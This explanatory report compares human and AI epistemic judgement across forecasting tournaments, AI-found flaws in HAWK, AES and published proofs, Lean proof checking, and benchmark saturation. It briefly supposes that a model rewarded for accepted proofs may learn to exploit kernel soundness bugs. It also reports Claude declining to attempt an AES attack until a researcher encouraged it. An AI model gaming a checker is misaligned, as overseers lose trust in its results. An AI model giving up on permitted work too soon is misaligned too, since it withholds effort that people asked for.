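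Some superforecasters expected the final part of their lead over AI to persist. One, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, thought closing it would be "brutally hard for AI" because it required excellent calibration and knowing when not to be confident. This is the human advantage in epistemic judgement people have most often claimed, but it is now too small to detect on short-term questions with clear answers.

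The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people, but he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). He has worked with a company that makes AI forecasters. He still thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but he now thinks judgement matters less for forecasting than he once believed. People often rely on judgement because thorough research would take too long. A machine can do in half an hour what would take him a week, and one system read election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

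If he is right, forecasters with equal scores may not have equal judgement, because more thorough research can make up for poorer intuition. Humans could still have an advantage where little relevant information exists, since more research helps less there. But an advantage limited to such cases will shrink as machines find ways to research more.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) goes further than the tournament results, claiming that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. It also cites the Metaculus Cup, an open competition separate from the contests with the Pros. When Astral Codex Ten published *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* in July, people had taken the first two places in the latest Cup and an AI system had come third. On 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the next Cup, including first. The Cup shows that some bots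 can beat strong people, but its leaderboard depends partly on who enters and how many questions they answer. The tests against Pros are good evidence that AI forecasters equal the best people, but there is not yet good evidence that they beat them.

### Questions the tournaments cannot settle

Both series use questions that somebody has already made precise. Good Judgment argues that people are still better at choosing what to ask. In its trials, AI systems wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data, left unclear what would count as a "yes", or missed the political context. It published no scores for this, and it sells question writing as a service. *AIA Forecaster* also questions the relevance of existing benchmarks, which include questions on chess ratings and podcast rankings. Accuracy on such questions is weak evidence that a system would be accurate about events such as coups.

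People may also still lead on conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a stock market crash if a particular party wins an election. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions. The experts he spoke to believed machines still trailed the best superforecasters, but would not guess whether machines were better or worse than an average clever person. The experts expected machines to improve gradually.

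A decision-maker usually wants to know what her choice would cause, which is even harder to know. If a bad economy leads voters to elect a party and then continues, the party's victory will predict a bad economy without causing it. Nobody can rerun an election to check. The institute is therefore testing forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. The results may not carry over to real politics, but they would at least give researchers something to check causal forecasts against.

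Long-term forecasts are hard to test simply because they take years to resolve. A ten-year forecast made in July 2024 cannot receive its final score until 2034, and developers will have replaced the model behind it many times by then. ForecastBench scores unresolved market questions by how close the forecast is to the crowd's latest view, which would penalise a forecaster who is right before everyone else. Metaculus's contests use questions that resolve within months. Neither can yet show whether people or machines are better at forecasting the next decade.

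Forecasts of rare events are difficult to evaluate for a different reason. Suppose 100 independent disasters each have a 1% chance of happening this year. One forecaster gives each of them 1%, and another gives each of them zero. There is a 37% chance that none happens, in which case the second forecaster gets a perfect score and beats the first. Even over many years, the first forecaster's average Brier score is better by only (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001. Differences a hundred times larger were hard to detect in the tournaments. These scores are therefore little help to a government that needs to know whether the risk of a pandemic is 1% or zero before deciding whether to prepare for one.

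Good average results can also hide errors on important questions. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), an analysis of about one million questions and contracts found that crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some very important areas. An AI system that learns from those crowds or copies their prices could inherit the bias.

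Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. In November, Claude and a mathematician at Anthropic proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A 5% forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.90. One such miss is compatible with good calibration, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but missing in the same direction every year is not. The human forecasters judged AI progress no better than the machines did.

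## What people and machines have caught in real work

In real work, nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a cipher or a proof to check findings against. Reported discoveries can therefore show what people and machines are able to find, but not how often they succeed. If a machine finds even one flaw that experts missed, that refutes the claim that machines can only repeat what people already know. Estimating a success rate would also require records of the searches that found nothing, and people seldom publish those.

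The published cases are also a biased selection. Companies that sell models have good reason to publicise their own best results and their rivals' worst mistakes. Errors that nobody has noticed are missing.

### A weakness in HAWK

A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since. HAWK was a proposed signature scheme meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team that included Leiden researchers designed it. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) then described a much faster attack, which the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found while working with one researcher.

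HAWK's security relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in such a lattice could use it in an attack, but had left open whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. Claude found such a symmetry, which cut the expected number of steps needed to recover the secret key in a small version of the scheme from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended, which removes much of the scheme's appeal.

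Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice such as how to keep track of ideas. The result was easy to confirm because the attack is a program that anyone can run.

HAWK is good evidence that a machine can find a flaw that specialists have missed, though it is weaker evidence that the machine is the better reviewer. HAWK was under review for two years, but nobody has reported how many hours experts spent on it or what they would have found with $100,000 to spend. Flaws also emerged late in earlier rounds of such competitions. One candidate, SIKE, turned out to be so weak that a laptop could break it in an hour.

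Claude Mythos Preview also improved the best attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. The simplified version scrambles data in seven rounds, while the full AES-128 uses ten. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but the attacker must first get 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted, so nobody can run it to see whether it recovers the key. The researchers had to check the argument instead. The model found the attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers, so specialists might have been quicker.

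### Mistakes in the answer key

A machine can expose human errors even when nobody asked it to check. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from experts in theoretical physics, who also supplied the answers. A typical calculation would take a leading specialist up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each.

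Astra's answers to several other problems differed from the experts' and at first seemed wrong. When the organisers consulted the experts, each disagreement turned out to come from a subtle mistake in the expert's solution, and Astra's answer matched the corrected version. Many of the experts had started with a considerable advantage, because they only needed to adapt a calculation from one of their recent papers.

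Astra's answers revealed the errors, but people confirmed them. The organisers had little reason to recheck answers on which Astra and the expert agreed, so a mistake that both had made would have gone unnoticed. Some of the experts had used AI tools to find their answers, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in six widely used physics benchmarks. Physicists examined cases that the benchmarks had scored as model errors. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, they traced 148 of 152 such cases to a faulty question, reference answer or grading program, and the other four to the model. In one case, a program gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the answer key had the same quantity written as √6*P*/18.

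On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. A flawed question that the model had passed, perhaps by making the same mistake as the answer key, would have stayed in. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written benchmark, the model's score rose from 47% to 79% after correction. But only 116 of the 202 questions remained, so its average number of correct answers per attempt fell from about 96 to 91. The audit is strong evidence that these answer keys contain many mistakes, but the corrected scores may be somewhat too high.

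### Errors in published mathematics

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), the mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez describes using AI over a few months in 2026 to check a few dozen published papers in his areas of interest. The AI reported a mistake in five of them. He checked all five reports himself and found them correct. Some of the mistakes were serious, and the AI gave counterexamples to theorems as stated.

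One of the five was Castillo-Ramirez's own paper from 2023. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that a proof in the paper's last section misdescribed certain transformations, though the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author had noticed the same mistake a few months earlier, but the model had not been told of it. Castillo-Ramirez had also wondered for some time whether that section was correct.

Five correct reports out of five is weak evidence of high precision, because a checker whose reports were right only 55% of the time would still get five in a row about once in twenty tries. Recall is unknown, because Castillo-Ramirez does not know what the AI missed in the other papers. But he points out that he can confirm a specific counterexample in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. This practical advantage does not depend on the AI's precision or recall.

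### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof checker certifies every step. Lean, the one most popular with mathematicians, is a programming language for writing statements and proofs. In Lean, a proof of "*P* implies *Q*" is a function that turns any proof of *P* into a proof of *Q*. A part of Lean called the kernel accepts a use of this function only if it is applied to a proof of *P*. If the proof is of something slightly weaker, the kernel rejects the step, however convincing it looks to a reader. The kernel checks the whole proof in this way, down to the axioms.

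The kernel is small and is the only part of Lean that has to be right for a proof to be trustworthy. A language model can search for a proof by guesswork, because the kernel checks the finished proof regardless of where it came from. Lean can also export a proof for independent programs to check, as its creator notes in *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026).

The main obstacle to checking proofs by machine used to be translating them into formal language. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to about 500,000 lines (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In 2026, Anthropic's AI took 11 days to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.

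### Seventeen million lines in a day

On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to read it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct after settling four questions.

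| Question | How the communities settled it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the statements |
| Is every step valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof |

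The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. Its statement in Lean is very short: if *s* is a complex number at which the function equals zero, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained this wording when *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described it, well over a year before the proof. So neither Alpöge nor Claude could have weakened the statement to make it easier to prove.

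The log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) shows that two independently written checkers had accepted the full proof by the evening of its release, one in about 28 minutes and the other in just over three. Another command listed every axiom that the main theorems relied on and found only Lean's three standard ones, which ruled out an unproved assumption hidden in the 17 million lines. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool built on the same company's models, but the results came from the checkers, and other people could repeat the checks.

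Repeating these checks takes a powerful computer. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog about Lean, describes an attempt to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran out of memory. The blogger could confirm that the proof compiled only after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The exported Riemann proof is easier to check independently, since the fastest checker needs only about 50 gigabytes.

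In this case programs did nearly all the verification, and no unaided person could have done it. Human experts contributed mainly by agreeing on the statement in advance.

### When the checker is wrong

A kernel is also a program, so it can contain mistakes. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof had no marked gaps, but it was invalid because it exploited a flaw in the kernel. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post quoting the developers' account, says that three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain falsehood. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

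The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) adds that an independent checker, nanoda, did not have this flaw but had a different one. Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both flaws. A week earlier the developers had fixed another kernel flaw, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026).

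Such flaws matter more when machines write the proofs. A mathematician is unlikely to hit a flaw in the kernel by accident, but a model that developers reward for every accepted proof may learn to look for one. The communities that certified the Riemann proof therefore used checkers written in several programming languages. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound. People and machines both helped to find the flaws of July 2026, so the episode does not show that either is better at protecting the checker.

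### Is it the right theorem?

No kernel can check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A sound kernel will therefore reject any attempted proof of it. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof that establishes less than its readers think.

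Longer definitions make this harder to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. To be sure what it proves, someone would have to read roughly 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptions that belong to no infinite family. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is reasonable evidence that no group is missing from the list, since a missing group would make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence that none of the definitions is so loose that it includes too much.

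Readers can also mistake what a formal proof covers. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more than it did, so anyone who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "checked" would have been misled by their own assumption. Three papers without code, 0.4% of the collection, have since been retracted because of a sign error. The true share of wrong papers could be higher, since many had not been systematically checked.

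#### The Yang–Mills committee

The best-documented case of people checking a formal statement concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory. In its pure form, the theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. In late October 2026 OpenAI announced a machine proof that the theory exists, meaning it is mathematically well defined. The company gave the material to five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the Millennium Prize problem on the theory.

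A week later, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and statements in the Lean proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Their final verdict on this first submission was favourable, but they found two faults. The theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. OpenAI's material also did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests.

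In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues say that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". This explains why they took weeks to check the Yang–Mills proof, while checking the Riemann proof took a day. Mathlib already contained an accepted statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but the committee had to work out for itself what would count as constructing Yang–Mills theory.

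The committee's secrecy also prevented anyone outside the group from looking for errors. On 5 November, the committee was still withholding both the Lean proof and the 1,147-page written version despite pressure from mathematicians, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026). It later decided to stop delaying releases until physicists had openly discussed the policy, and published the rest of the material marked as unassessed.

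The case shows that human experts can catch a mismatch that a proof checker cannot. Nobody has reported giving a language model the same task, so the case does not show that experts are better at it than a model. The committee's independence may have mattered as much as its expertise, since OpenAI had chosen the test for its own claim. An independent AI system might also have noticed that the test was too weak. People's authority to decide what their field means by "Yang–Mills theory" is more secure than any advantage in catching mismatches, but it comes more from their role than from their skill.

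#### Credit and the Erdős problems

Crediting a discovery fairly depends partly on knowing the earlier literature. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing these problems, replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. He listed a problem as "open" whenever he did not know of a solution himself. Weil deleted the announcement.

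The mistake in this episode was mainly in how people described the model's result. The model had found relevant papers that the keeper of the list had missed, which is a useful form of checking. Bloom caught the false claim because he knew what his own label meant, which a model could also have known if someone had told it.

### Machines that gave up too soon

In several of these cases, a machine also misjudged what was possible. When the Anthropic researcher first asked Claude to improve the attack on AES, it declined to try, saying that this was the most-studied cipher of its kind and that there was "nothing easy to find". The researcher replied that models tend to think such problems are impossible and need a good amount of prompting. Claude then reorganised its search and, after a few more encouraging messages, found the new attack.

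GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake in TheoPhysEval. Without access to the web, it wrongly rejected two solvable problems as impossible.

In the AES case, a researcher was right to overrule Claude's verdict. But the researcher had no special knowledge of ciphers, and Claude's pessimism was reasonable given how many experts had already studied AES. Anthropic does not report how often similar encouragement led to days of fruitless and expensive work, so we cannot infer much from this success about whether people generally judge such prospects better. Claude can also sometimes correct this kind of mistake without a person. During the work on HAWK, one copy of Claude dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but a second copy pursued it until both agreed that the attack worked.

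## How quickly human baselines have been passed

Researchers use benchmarks to measure how fast the human lead is shrinking, because cases from real work show what machines can find but are too scattered to show the pace. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers can compare each new model with earlier ones and sometimes with people. It is saturated when the top scores are so high that it no longer distinguishes between the best systems. Several benchmarks that were meant to stay hard for years were saturated in little more than a year.

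### How to build a test of reasoning

A test of reasoning needs questions that are hard to answer but easy to mark. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues built GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same field tried to answer them. Skilled people from other fields then tried, with free use of the web, and spent over half an hour per question on average. They got about a third right, compared with a quarter expected from guessing.

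Guessing is less of a problem in FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Each problem asks for a definite answer, such as a very large number, which a program compares with the stored one. The hardest problems, in Tier 4, are research-level. A model can reach the right answer through a wrong argument, so a high score is good evidence that it can find answers but weaker evidence that it can tell a valid proof from an invalid one.

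Benchmark builders usually keep the answers off the web, and sometimes the questions too, because a model trained on them could repeat them. They also want questions that current models get wrong. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025 with about 2,500 questions from specialists around the world. They had tested each candidate question on leading models and dropped those the models could answer.

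This filter creates part of the human lead at launch. Suppose a model and a group of specialists each answer 600 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The test's builders drop the 600 questions that the model got right. On the remaining 400, the model scores zero and the specialists get 240 right, or 60%, so the finished test shows a 60-point human lead.

The filter also exaggerates later progress. A second model that is no better than the first, but makes unrelated mistakes, would score 60% on the same 400 questions and appear to have closed the gap immediately. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the true effect is smaller, but it accounts for some of the early rise in scores on any filtered test.

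The filter also distorts tests of calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right. The filter removes those 80 questions and leaves 20 on which the model was 80% confident and always wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite calibration errors of more than 70 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam as evidence that models do not detect their own errors. The models probably were overconfident, but a test made up of questions that models got wrong cannot measure how overconfident they were.

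### Five tests and their dates

The ARC-AGI tests, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, measure how well a solver copes with something new. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to an unstated rule and must apply the rule to another grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses small games that come without instructions. Margondai and colleagues collected the launch figures below for GPQA and ARC-AGI-2, and Latent Space reported the September 2026 scores, which are for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

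| Test | Launch | Human baseline and who set it | Best score at launch | Passed or saturated | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | November 2023 | 65%, specialists recruited by the builders | 39% | During 2024 | 87.7% (December 2024) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | None | Under 10% | No baseline to pass | 79% on corrected physics questions (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 62% of attempts, people recruited by ARC Prize | Under 5% | Early 2026 | 84.6% (February 2026) |
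| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | None | About 5% | September 2026 | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 100%, ARC Prize's test players | Under 1% | September 2026 | 99.9% (September 2026) |

Two of the five tests have no human baseline, so nobody can say when a machine passed people on them. The 79% for Humanity's Last Exam comes from the physics audit described earlier, which removed many of the questions, so it is not a score on the whole exam.

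The specialists' 65% on GPQA rises to 74% if mistakes they later recognised are excluded. The 65% also comes from a broad set of questions, while the machine's 87.7% comes from a subset called Diamond. Diamond favours questions that the checking specialists had answered correctly. When OpenAI gave it to a fresh group of specialists, they scored about 70%, still below the machine.

People succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts at ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Essentially every task was solved by at least one person, so a crowd would score close to 100%. Google reported a score of 84.6% for its Gemini 3 Deep Think model, which is above the average for human attempts but below what a crowd would score.

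Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose fastest, from almost nothing to saturation in six months, but part of the rise may come from a change in how the test was run. MindStudio, a software company, points out that Astra used an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step of a game to the next, while the older models on OpenAI's chart were tested under less favourable conditions. It is reasonable to let a product preserve its reasoning in a test if it normally does so, but the comparison with the older models is unfair.

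The International Mathematical Olympiad avoids most of these problems, because its questions are new each year and thousands of people attempt comparable papers. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, but experts had to translate the problems into formal language and the systems ran for days. A year later the company's Gemini Deep Think worked in ordinary language within the human time limit and scored 35, which the organisers certified as a gold-medal result.

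### Why some gaps close first

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* explains the order in which AI passed the human baselines on these tests. In reinforcement learning, a model learns more from each attempt when the checker is better. Wei's law is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the result is to verify. He lists five conditions that make verification easy. The table applies them to a competition problem and to one of his examples of something hard to verify, the claim that people should eat only bison and broccoli.

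| Condition | Competition problem with an answer key | Benefits of a new diet |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Mostly |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | No, it takes years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Only with many groups of volunteers |
| The check tracks quality closely | Yes | No, people differ and give up diets |
| Solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed | Only by averaging over many problems | Yes |

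Karpathy gives a similar account in *Verifiability*, based on what models can practise. A model can practise a task if it can start again after a failure, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each. He compares this with older software, which automated whatever people could specify step by step. He expects progress to lag on tasks that models cannot practise, because there they have to rely on imitating people or on skills that carry over from other tasks.

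Tasks can be hard to check for different reasons. Some checks are expensive, as when a specialist has to spend a week on a proof. Others are slow, as when a business plan made today will not succeed or fail until next year. Developers can pay for expensive checks, and they can avoid delays by training on old cases whose outcomes are known. The hardest tasks to check are those that *Benchmarking Real Work* calls fuzzy, where the goal is unclear or nobody can tell whether someone has achieved it. One example is an editor's decision about which of two sound papers matters more.

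### Does the law hold?

Wei's main evidence is that almost all popular benchmarks of the past ten years met the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of them. But he also notes that a benchmark that fails those conditions would be unlikely to become popular. The record therefore contains too few hard-to-check tests to show whether AI solved the easy-to-check ones faster. Ease of checking is also hard to separate from other causes, because code and mathematics are plentiful in training data and developers have strong commercial reasons to work on code.

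A second part of the law is that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. No result could refute this, because it has no deadline and any failure could mean that the task was impossible. Elsewhere in the essay, Wei goes further and expects AI to solve, within the next few years, every solvable problem that meets all five conditions. If several developers trained AI for years on a task that met all five and still failed, that would be strong evidence against his prediction.

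Factoring a 600-digit number into two primes is not such a task, even though one multiplication checks the answer, because a wrong guess gives no sign of how close it came. It therefore fails the fifth condition. Anyone can see whether a robot has loaded the dishwasher, yet Margondai and colleagues cite a finding from 2026 that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Each attempt takes minutes and needs a real kitchen that someone has to tidy afterwards. Karpathy's version explains this better than a rule about checking alone, since the obstacle is the time and work that practice takes.

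The law also predicts that models will improve more slowly where nobody can write an answer key. Results from GDPval, an OpenAI test, fit that prediction poorly. The test consists of 1,320 pieces of real work from 44 occupations, such as reports and plans. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience compare the machine's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. According to Margondai and colleagues, the best model of 2025 did at least as well as the human expert in just under half of the comparisons, and performance had roughly tripled in the year since the 2024 generation. However, OpenAI's own models were among those it tested, and the graders often disagreed.

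METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested judgement more directly in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. Yet they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" it a year earlier. Presumably a design can meet the bar without being worth running.

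In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is the clearest recent result in people's favour, and the task tests epistemic judgement as directly as any test does. But philosophical arguments have no agreed correct scores, so the models were presumably graded against other people's scores. If so, a model that judged the arguments better than those people did would have been marked down for disagreeing with them.

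These gains show that models can improve without an automatic score. They would count against Wei's view only if they came as quickly as gains on checkable tasks, and METR has too few tasks to compare the two rates. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that this kind of work is inherently hard to study and even harder to quantify (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

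Developers can also turn a hard check into an easy one. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics contest and test cases for a program, which take work to prepare but make every later check easy. The CRED codebook did something similar for errors in economics papers, where recall rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. Forecasts take months to check, but past events provide many known answers, and the human lead in forecasting shrank to a statistical tie within two years. If the law is roughly right, people will keep a lead longest on questions for which nobody can prepare an answer key, which are also the questions where it is hardest to show that people are right.

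### Tasks measured in human time

Scores on different benchmarks have no common unit, so METR measured the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. The model itself usually finishes several times faster than a person.

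METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on each task. It combines their successful times by a geometric mean, so that times of one hour and four hours count as two hours. Models then attempt the same tasks repeatedly, and a program scores the results. If *p* is a model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, METR fits a curve of the form

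ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*.

A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is *t* = 2^(α/β).

The same curve gives horizons at other levels of reliability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two numbers imply a β of about 0.41. Extending the curve to 99% success would give a horizon of about seven seconds. That figure is unreliable because METR has almost no data there, but it shows that a 50% horizon is of little use to an employer who needs work to be right every time.

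METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, on tasks about as long as its 50% time horizon, succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This makes the 50% figure more useful than it sounds, because someone who learned which tasks were in the reliable third could hand them over with some confidence.

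The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, and METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. By May 2026, METR was running out of tasks long enough to measure the newest models. It estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, which The Decoder reported as the upper end of what METR could measure. METR added longer tasks in November. Faisal writes that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

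#### How solid the numbers are

When few tasks are hard enough, small choices in the analysis matter more. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. In the November version, most of the human times are estimates.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They assumed only that difficulty increases with the time a task takes humans, whereas METR's formula assumes a straight-line relationship. For tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for the models hardly rose. A model that advances from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks has therefore achieved much less than one that advances from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain. They do not dispute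 that the horizons have grown exponentially.

METR counts only successful human attempts, which makes a task look shorter, and so easier, than it was for the group as a whole. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. An error in the opposite direction is also likely, because the hired professionals were new to each task, and someone who already knew the code would have needed less time. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested.

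The doubling time is therefore more trustworthy than the level. Growth is so fast that an error in the level matters little. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months of growth at the latest pace.

### When a score overstates ability

If a model saw test questions in training, it may recall the answers instead of working them out. This problem is called contamination. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix reported faults in public programs. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which models had to name the faulty file from the report alone. The models succeeded far more often on programs in the benchmark than on others, which suggests they were relying on memory.

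One audit found errors in 6.5% of the answers in the answer key for MMLU, a popular exam that covers dozens of subjects. Someone who solved every question correctly would score about 93.5%, and a model that scored 97% would probably have learned some of the key's errors.

Contamination cannot explain most of the recent rise, however. It might have affected FrontierMath scores, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems. But GPT-6 Astra also solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics calculations and seven of First Proof's ten latest problems, and the answers to either set could not have been in any model's training data.

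Weak human baselines are a more persistent problem. Kang and colleagues reviewed the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images and found that 52 gave no human baseline. Of the 49 that did, only one stated how much time its human participants had. Under the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers who publish no human comparison should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

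A published baseline can also understate human ability. In one study that Margondai and colleagues discuss, a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed between 80% and 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from a medical journal, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists, the cases were extreme, and the researchers did not let them use a search engine or consult a colleague. The result shows that the system knows a great deal of medicine, but not whether it would outperform a hospital's own specialists in their everyday work.

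Whether AI agents pass a human baseline can depend on the time allowed. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

Reliability matters most in the work people now do checking machines. A checker that is right half the time on hard cases is useless to anyone who can't tell which half. METR says that horizons at 50% and 80% success rates have followed similar trends, and expects the same at higher rates. If so, machines will still become reliable, only later. Opus 4.5's two horizons are 3.4 doublings apart, or about a year at the latest pace. However, The Decoder reports that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models, even though its 50% horizon had set a record.

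### A list of lasting advantages

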